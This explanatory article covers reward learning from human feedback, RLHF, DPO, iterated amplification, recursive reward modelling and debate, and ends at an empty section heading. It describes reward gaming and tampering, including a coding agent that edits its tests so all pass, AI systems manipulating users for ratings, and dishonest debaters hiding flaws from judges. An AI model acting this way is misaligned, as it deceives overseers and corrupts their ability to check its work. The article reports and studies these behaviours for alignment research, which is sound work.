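# Learning Rewards from Human Feedback: Reward Modelling, Iterated Amplification and How Learned Rewards Fail

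## How a reward function is learned from human judgements

Reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. Hand-written goals fail in such cases, so people instead judge samples of behaviour, and a statistical model learns to predict their judgements. The system then trains to score well under that model. Researchers developed the approach on small control problems, simulated robots and video games. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has been best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in building chat assistants.

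In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

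DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners case as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the bonus for a move equals the change in a value the designer assigns to each position, so the bonuses around a loop add up to zero. The targets in CoastRunners did not meet this condition, because they gave the agent reward on every lap.

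The learning algorithm worked correctly here. The failure came from the difference between the proxy reward, which is the score that training increases, and the intended objective, which is what the people training a system want it to do, whether or not they can state it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. At each step the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions, for instance "heater on below 70". A trajectory is the record of states and actions over one run. Reinforcement learning starts with a more or less random policy, tries it out, and adjusts it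 so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

A thermostat's reward is easy to write because a thermometer measures nearly everything that people want from a thermostat. Few tasks can be measured so easily. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how to construct one.

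### Demonstrations and comparisons

One way around the problem is to learn from an expert's demonstrations of the task. Imitation learning copies the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, show that text generation fits this framework closely. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with the token appended. Every part of the problem is known except the reward, which has to be learned from data.

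Real experts are inconsistent, so inferring a reward from their choices requires an assumption about how they choose that allows for mistakes. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use a standard assumption from the economics of choice. The expert picks each option with a probability proportional to some default probability multiplied by the exponential of the option's reward, so a higher reward makes an option more likely but never certain. The method then finds the reward that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. They point out that a weakness of this method is that it requires the full set of options the expert could have taken. When a person is writing a paragraph, that set contains every possible paragraph.

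Demonstrations are also limited in a more basic way, because somebody must be able to give them. Christiano and colleagues had in mind robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which no person can steer well. A person who could never drive such a robot through a backflip can still watch two attempts and point to the better one. Comparisons therefore extend reward learning to tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

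Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into a general programme. They separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. People judge outcomes, a reward model is trained on their judgements, and reinforcement learning is used to find actions that lead to outcomes the model scores highly. A demonstrator has to work out personally how to achieve the goal, and they argue that this is why methods that follow demonstrations do not usually perform far above the human level.

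Leike and colleagues' programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can take as much knowledge as giving it, and suggest that it holds again if the system is asked to explain its answer. That seems right when the explanation is a mathematical proof, but it is less obvious when the system has learned to make its explanations convincing.

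Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade. A reward model can learn from a small sample of human judgements and then grade all of the experience in people's place. This substitution makes the method attractive, but it also causes its characteristic failures.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

A comparison contains no number, only a choice. To get from choices to scores, nearly all of this work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

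P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modelling a fallible judge, who perceives each option's true score plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probabilities of the judge's choices match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. In their work, the options were short video clips, and a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step.

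Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A on 73 per cent of occasions. Training then compares the prediction with what the person did, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log P(the option that the person chose).

The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if they choose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss over all comparisons. A judgement for A widens the gap between A and B slightly, and a judgement for B narrows it by about 2.7 times as much. Over many judgements of the same pair, these effects balance when people choose A 73 per cent of the time, so the size of the gap comes to reflect how reliably people prefer one answer to the other.

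The gap between two answers' fitted scores shows how often people choose one over the other, but not why. If 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the gap is the same as if all 100 slightly prefer A but 27 choose B by mistake. The scores also have no natural zero, so answers scored 2 and 1 produce the same predictions as answers scored 102 and 101. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no single reward function fits the comparisons best. Fixing the score of one reference option removes this ambiguity, though it does no harm in training, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change their order or spacing.

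People sometimes choose the worse option by mistake, and one such error can distort the whole fit. When the gap in predicted reward is 10, the formula gives the worse option almost no chance of being chosen, so a mistaken choice adds a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the probability of either choice from falling below 0.05 and limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3.

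### The procedure for language models

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that became standard. They started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of internet text. Such a model produces plausible continuations of a document, so it may well follow a question with more questions rather than an answer. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired them as labellers, and trained the model in three stages.

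In the first stage, the labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from labellers and some from OpenAI customers. This supervised fine-tuning produced a model that at least tries to follow instructions.

In the second stage, the researchers sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A single ranking produced many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass. They fixed this by treating all pairs from a prompt as one unit. The reward model was a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number instead of a next-token prediction. Even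 for the largest policy, with 175 billion parameters, they used a reward model with 6 billion, partly because training one as large as the policy could be unstable.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers. This set-up is much simpler than the thermostat's. As Lambert notes, the prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, a single reward arrives at the end, and the next prompt does not depend on the last answer.

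Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These effects are large, but they were measured by the same kind of judgement that had supplied the training signal.

The second and third stages can alternate, with people judging new answers from the current policy and the reward model learning from their judgements. Human judgements of the policy's current behaviour, collected throughout training, are called online feedback. Ouyang and colleagues collected some, but most of their comparisons used answers from models that had only been through the first stage. The reward model therefore had to score many answers of a kind that was rare in its training data, and statistical models are least reliable on such inputs.

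That is the main reason for a further term in the objective. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the policy at the start of the third stage. The policy does not simply maximise reward. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. To calculate it, one samples answers from the new policy, takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages the results. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the policy close to answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

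The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues use the same rule to model an inconsistent expert rather than a trained machine.

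To see how much β matters, suppose there are only two answers, a better one with reward 2 and a starting probability of 10 per cent, and a worse one with reward 1 and a starting probability of 90 per cent. With β at 1, the better answer's probability rises to 23 per cent and the KL divergence is about 0.07. With β at 0.5, the probability reaches 45 per cent. With β at 0.1, it reaches 99.96 per cent and the divergence is about 2.3. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

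The exponential also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by one point, a β of 0.1 multiplies that answer's weight by about 22,000. Real training runs only approach the optimum, and people usually stop them well before they reach it, but the formula explains why small errors in a learned reward can have large effects under strong optimisation, and why those effects concentrate on whatever the reward model overrates most. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward, a score that an experimenter treats as the intended objective, falls. Later experiments measured where that stage begins. Ouyang and colleagues had already added their per-token penalty to reduce the problem, but the penalty discourages all movement alike, including movement towards better answers.

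### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum can run backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be best for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward part is Z(x), since nobody can add up a quantity over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is identical for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that refers to no separate reward model. If the person chose A over B,

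loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

This is the cross-entropy loss from before, with an answer's score now defined as β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on a set of comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With β at 0.1, the gap in implicit scores is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is only 53 per cent. For that prediction to reach the 73 per cent of the earlier example, training would have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 22,000.

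Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality. Each reward function that a Bradley-Terry model could learn has a policy that represents it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO matched or beat PPO in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

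DPO is simple, but it still relies on the preference model's assumptions and is affected by the labellers' mistakes. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy never generates new answers to be scored during training. As of 2026, Lambert thinks that methods based on reinforcement learning still do better in practice, although they take far more engineering effort. He admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

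### Model graders, rubrics and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. The oldest substitute used at scale is a language model that compares answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles. A feedback model receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. A reward model is then trained on these choices in the usual way. In early versions, the choice was whichever letter, A or B, the feedback model gave a higher probability. Lambert reports that graders now more often write out their reasoning before they choose. Such graders are called generative reward models.

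For some tasks, a program can mark the model's output by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or by running code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert traces its growth through published training recipes. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on roughly a million examples of instruction following, then a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that followed soon after, was trained mainly with automatic checks, with a final stage that combined them with preference reward models. Several developers have since begun to train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten, so the behaviour of a single released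 model may derive from many different reward functions.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks have no rule that could score an answer. Rubrics, which spread from late 2024, are meant as a partial substitute. A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, and a grading model checks the answer against each. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt asking for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten items are hard rules, for example that the answer names exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles about qualities such as clarity and engaging language.

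Rubrics for science questions can give each item a weight. In one published set of instructions for writing them, each rubric has 7 to 20 items, with up to 5 points for essential facts and weights of −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. Lambert considers it established that rubrics improve scientific reasoning and factuality.

A language model writes those science rubrics from a reference answer. This is usual, because each training prompt needs its own rubric. People therefore influence the trained model's behaviour less directly, through the instructions for writing rubrics, the reference answers and the choice of grader. An automatic check is more exact, but it measures something narrower than what people want. A correct final number can follow from wrong reasoning, and code can pass every test and still be unusable. All these methods produce a proxy reward, which the penalised objective treats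 in the same way as a score learned from human comparisons.

### Gaming, tampering and the measurement of error

Leike and colleagues use the term reward hacking for when an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They divide it into reward gaming and reward tampering, according to where the loophole lies. In reward gaming, the reward function works as built but gives a high score to something undesired, as with the boat in the lagoon. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that runs it, or the memory that holds the score. Their example is Super Mario World, which has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in theory use this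 flaw to give itself a higher score.

A programming agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes can game that reward by writing a function that returns the expected outputs for exactly the inputs in the tests and fails on everything else. If it instead edits the test program so that every test reports a pass, it is tampering. A more accurate reward function, with better tests or better-informed judges, can in principle end gaming, but it does nothing against tampering. Preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware around the reward and protection of the feedback. In 2018 Leike and colleagues considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived and named gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

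An agent that earns a high score through strange behaviour may have found a good solution or exploited a flaw in the task's setup. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that no human expert would have recommended, and the move helped it win the game. Leike and colleagues compare that move with the exploitation of a bug in a simulator, since in both cases the agent seems to have found something its designers had not thought of. Only the intended objective distinguishes the two. The rules of Go define that objective, but in other tasks it exists, if at all, in what people want.

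The same difficulty arises in measuring how wrong a learned reward is. Developers can easily measure how well a reward model predicts human choices it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their labellers at a time. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, so by this measure the models had little room to improve. But this measures agreement with labellers, so if most of them overlook a false claim in a fluent answer, a reward model that also overlooks it scores higher than one that catches it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that the labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could only guess what each customer had meant.

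In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning on games and simulated robots with known reward functions. They hid the reward function from the agent, used it to generate preferences, trained the agent on those comparisons alone, and then measured how much of the real reward it collected. Without a known reward function, people have to judge whether the behaviour meets the goal, and they note that this is the situation in which the method is actually needed. Measuring the error in a learned reward requires something to compare it with, but for most of what people ask of a language model, the learned score is the only number available. Researchers who want to measure the error therefore have to supply a substitute for the missing quantity, such as a hidden game score, the verdicts of a larger model that are treated as correct, or the opinion of experts who had more time than the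 original labellers, and the error they report is the difference between the learned score and that substitute.

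## The argument for amplification and recursive reward modelling

Reward modelling works only if people can tell good results from bad ones, and for some tasks they can't. Machine code is too technical for most people to assess, a corporate network is too complex, and a gene released into an ecosystem may take years to show its effects. Leike and colleagues give these as cases where unaided people can't provide useful feedback. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to judge directly.

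Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Data on a design's long-run performance take about ten years to arrive, and people's immediate judgements may be far from the best possible. A developer could train an AI system on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the AI might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their proposal, iterated amplification, builds a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones.

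### Iterated amplification

The method starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. Amplify^H(X) means H working with several copies of X. Given a question, H thinks of a helpful subquestion, has a copy of X answer it, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. X then trains to predict H's final answer without help. Once X has improved, H and the new copies of X can answer harder questions, which gives X better answers to imitate. The process alternates between H answering questions with copies of X, often called amplification, and X learning to predict those answers, often called distillation.

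Four processes run in parallel:

1. Draw a question Q, let Amplify^H(X) answer it, and record the whole transcript: the question, each subquestion with X's answer, and H's final answer.
2. Train another model, H', to predict H's part of these transcripts, which means the subquestions and the final answer.
3. Draw many more questions, let Amplify^H'(X) answer them with H' in the person's place, and record each question with its answer.
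4. Train X on these pairs of questions and answers.

The predictor H' saves human labour. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions. H' keeps training because H reacts to X's answers, which keep changing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a looser arrangement in which the model sometimes takes the person's role, for instance when it is confident.

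Suppose a company has eight files of contracts and wants to know how many of the contracts contain a certain penalty clause. H has time to read only one file per question. Each training question covers one, two, four or eight files.

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the one-file questions by reading the file. X learns from many such answers to count the clause's occurrences in any single file. For two files, H can now ask one copy of X about each and add the answers. X trains on these totals until it can read two files and give the total directly. For four files, H asks about files 1–2 and files 3–4, and for eight files about 1–4 and 5–8. H never does more than read one file or add two numbers, but X eventually answers a question that H had no time to answer alone.

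The trained X answers directly and may use shortcuts that H never thought of. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal result as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. For eight files, the team would have 15 members, eight to read one file each and seven to add up the results.

The game-playing program AlphaZero trains in a similar loop. A search that uses its neural network finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network learns to predict what the search will find. But the rules of the game determine who won, and amplification has no external check like this. Its objective is defined only by how H splits questions and combines answers. This hardly matters for counting clauses, but in the transit problem H has to weigh cost against usefulness and risk, and X is supposed to learn those value judgements along with the facts.

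The method therefore assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue for this by comparing the copies to human organisations, which often achieve more than any of their members could alone. Copies of X should be easier to manage than people, since they have no careers or conflicting interests and can work one after another on tasks that people could not do in parallel. The copies also don't need to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one. But that gain has to exceed whatever X loses by imitating them imperfectly, or the next round will start from a weaker model. Christiano and colleagues' experiments used algorithmic problems and a hand-written program in place of H, so they could not test whether people can split up realistic tasks.

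The contract count also shows how errors can build up. Suppose each of the 15 steps is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent. The chance that all 15 are right is 0.98^15, or about 74 per cent. With 64 files there are 127 steps, and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. With 1,024 files, a 90 per cent chance of an error-free count would require an error rate of no more than about one in 19,000 steps.

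Repeating each step and taking a majority vote can help. With three independent attempts, the vote is wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 15 steps are right rises to about 98 per cent. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Random errors may also partly average out when X learns from many answers, but a consistent error, such as overlooking the clause whenever it appears in an appendix, would pass from each level to the next.

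### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed using earlier models to help the user judge later ones. They first train an agent by ordinary reward modelling on a task that the user can judge alone. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent's work, and in general agent k−1 helps the user judge agent k. Agent k−1 might summarise a large amount of material, supply background information, inspect agent k's internals or solve a subproblem that the user has set. Its task is to assist with the evaluation, which is different from agent k's task.

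The main example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it a reward, somebody would have to read each whole novel and decide how good it was. Assistant agents could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, so ordinary reward modelling can train the assistants. The user then judges the novel from their reports. This is much less work than reading it, although a novel can do well in every report and still be dull.

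The scheme inherits two assumptions from reward modelling: that a model can learn people's intentions, and that judging work is easier than doing it. In support of the first, Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want without much trouble, and that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The scheme depends more on the second assumption than ordinary reward modelling does, because each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise the chain of assistants will never reach a task that a person can judge alone.

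An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, is meant to make this plausible. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent has to find some behaviour x that the user accepts. In logic, this is ∃x φ(x), "there is an x for which φ(x) is true", where φ is the user's verdict. Many problems of this form are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. For example, known algorithms can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

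An assistant adds a second quantifier. Suppose agent 2 proposes a plan x, and agent 1 replies with the most serious objection y it can find. The user decides only whether the plan survives that objection. Agent 1 earns reward for objections that defeat the plan and agent 2 for plans that survive, so agent 2 must look for a plan that withstands every objection: ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). The user considers only one objection, but if agent 1 reliably finds the strongest one, no other objection would change the verdict. Each further agent adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". Mathematicians can express nearly every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, and Leike and colleagues infer that the method could cover a very general range of tasks.

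The analogy shows how much recursion could gain if it worked, but it gives only weak support to the assumption about judging. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, it doesn't follow that novels or economic policies are easy to check. The argument about objections also requires agent 1 to find the strongest objection, but a trained agent finds only the strongest one it can.

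The argument that the whole chain is safe has the form of a proof by induction. The first agent does what the user intends, because the user can judge its work. If agent k−1 does what the user intends, its help makes the user's judgements of agent k accurate, and training on those judgements makes agent k do what the user intends too. Leike and colleagues say this conclusion holds only if reward modelling succeeds at each step and something limits the accumulation of errors. They leave open whether errors grow or shrink along the chain.

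In a simple model, each level introduces one percentage point of new error and inherits c times the error of the level below. If c is 0.5, because the user notices many of the assistant's mistakes, the total never exceeds 2 per cent however long the chain is. If c is 1.5, because a slightly misleading assistant causes larger mistakes in the next agent, the total reaches about 49 per cent by the eighth level. Leike and colleagues suggest lowering the error with groups of agents that check one another, or with agents trained to look for mistakes. The induction argument by itself gives no reason to think that c is below 1.

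They class recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. In amplification as Christiano and colleagues first implemented it, H splits the question, and X learns to give the answer that H's reasoning leads to. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can do the task by any method, and the user splits only the evaluation. In the eight-file example, the agent would report a total, and the user might have assistants recount two of the files and look for the clause under unusual headings.

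Imitating an expert's reasoning should produce systems that people can understand and trust more easily, but the results depend on how good that reasoning is. Leike and colleagues doubt that such systems could compete economically with ones trained on outcomes. An agent trained on outcomes can find methods that no expert would think of, including ways to fool the evaluation. The two approaches may converge. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it.

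### Omissions and hidden side effects

A user who splits up an evaluation has to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if the novelist's assistants reported on plot, grammar, characters and prose but not on originality, a lightly edited copy of a forgotten novel would score well. They propose applying the method to the list of checks as well, so that one agent proposes the list and another suggests what it leaves out. Developers could also use feedback from what happens after the work is finished, though for slow tasks this brings back the delay that the method was meant to avoid.

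In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's proposal, and MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published it with Christiano's replies. The critique describes a harder version of the problem of omissions. Suppose a developer wants a program optimised for solving Rubik's Cube and for nothing else. Running the program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. So only success at the cube is easy to turn into a training signal. Adding more checks helps only against side effects that somebody has thought of.

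Yudkowsky saw exact imitation as a way around this, because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties. But he doubted that anyone could safely build one. An exact imitator needs all of the person's abilities in addition to its own, so he expected it to be dangerously powerful already. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. A system that thinks like a trustworthy person but slightly less well is probably safe, while one that merely looks human to an inspector could have any harmful property the inspector can't detect.

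Christiano agreed that developers could not rely on perfect imitation. He proposed that a more capable overseer, with some insight into the weaker agent's internal reasoning, should check its actions for side effects. Developers would also use other techniques to search for situations in which the agent would behave badly. Amplification is supposed to provide the overseer, since H with several copies of X should be more capable than the single copy being inspected. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of amplification in which the amplified system inspects the model whenever the model's training target changes. Christiano called both requirements hard problems and wrote that he would largely lose hope if either proved impossible.

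Language models have since made fluent imitation of human writing common, which counts against Yudkowsky's view that only a dangerously powerful system could manage it. This does not answer his question about imitations that differ from people in ways nobody can see.

### Tasks that resist splitting

Yudkowsky also asked how a large group of workers could invent something that none of them understands. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working at the end of that day. His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. The group might still produce it if each worker blindly followed instructions, like the person in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. But the workers'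 good intentions would then make no difference to the result, because none of them could tell what the whole group was doing.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned, meaning it acts as people intend, just because its parts are. He thought harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever output will win the most approval. If the first agents don't optimise in this way, and combining them doesn't introduce it, the combined system shouldn't either. He accepted that amplification would fail if that kind of optimisation were the only way to improve. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

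This disagreement matters more because there is no external score. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit, and has no other way to tell good moves from bad. Training a second network to imitate the output the first one gives after running longer would save time but could not raise that limit. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected people who think for long enough, even in short shifts, to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

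Even if X finds shortcuts, its training answers still come from splitting the task, so it has nothing to learn from when every way of splitting the task fails. This objection applies less to recursive reward modelling, because only the evaluation has to be split. For example, the workers who could never invent Hessian-free optimisation could still compare how quickly two networks learn.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

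Debate is closely related to both methods. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another criticises it. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

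*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that narrowing the dispute is necessary because an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short computation whose human-readable form is too long to write out. The judge sees only one path through the full argument and has to trust that a debater who knew of a mistake elsewhere would have pointed to it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this trust can fail, because in debates between people a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent could not locate.

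They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can then split each claim into smaller ranges, and the honest one still cannot identify a false claim.

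To a judge, this looks much like an honest but complicated proof that an opponent insists must contain a mistake. If 1 step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could not find a feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the original answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. After many rounds, the debater has usually collected enough false but plausible claims to support a wrong answer.

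Barnes and Christiano think this may limit amplification as well as debate. People can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it remains correct unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Long experience may justify an expert's 90 per cent confidence even if the expert cannot write out steps that a layperson could check.

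Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their debate protocol to remove the dishonest debater's advantage. The prover, Alice, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to find a flaw. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability with what his estimates one level down imply. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she named the wrong one.

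Suppose that Alice's answer is false and that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob rates each subclaim 90 per cent likely and says that one of them must be false, so the answer is false too. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's probability for it will be only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his next probability will be off by about one point. She can gain only by pointing to a definite error in Bob's probabilities, and she doesn't know of one.

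Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average gains without using much more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice who can answer all her own subquestions can win against any Bob if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if an error rate of at most ε in each subclaim can make its conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each can add up to 10 per cent. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which also defined stability differently.

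Instability makes true conclusions harder to defend. The honest prover's guaranteed expected reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With five levels, this is about 1 in 4,000 for a ρ of 4 and 1 in a million for a ρ of 10. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims at each level, and going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. Barnes and Christiano's concern therefore still applies in a milder form. Obfuscated arguments no longer win, but true conclusions also lose if every argument for them is long and unstable. The proofs also assume the final human judgement is correct.

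### From a correct reward to a reliable policy

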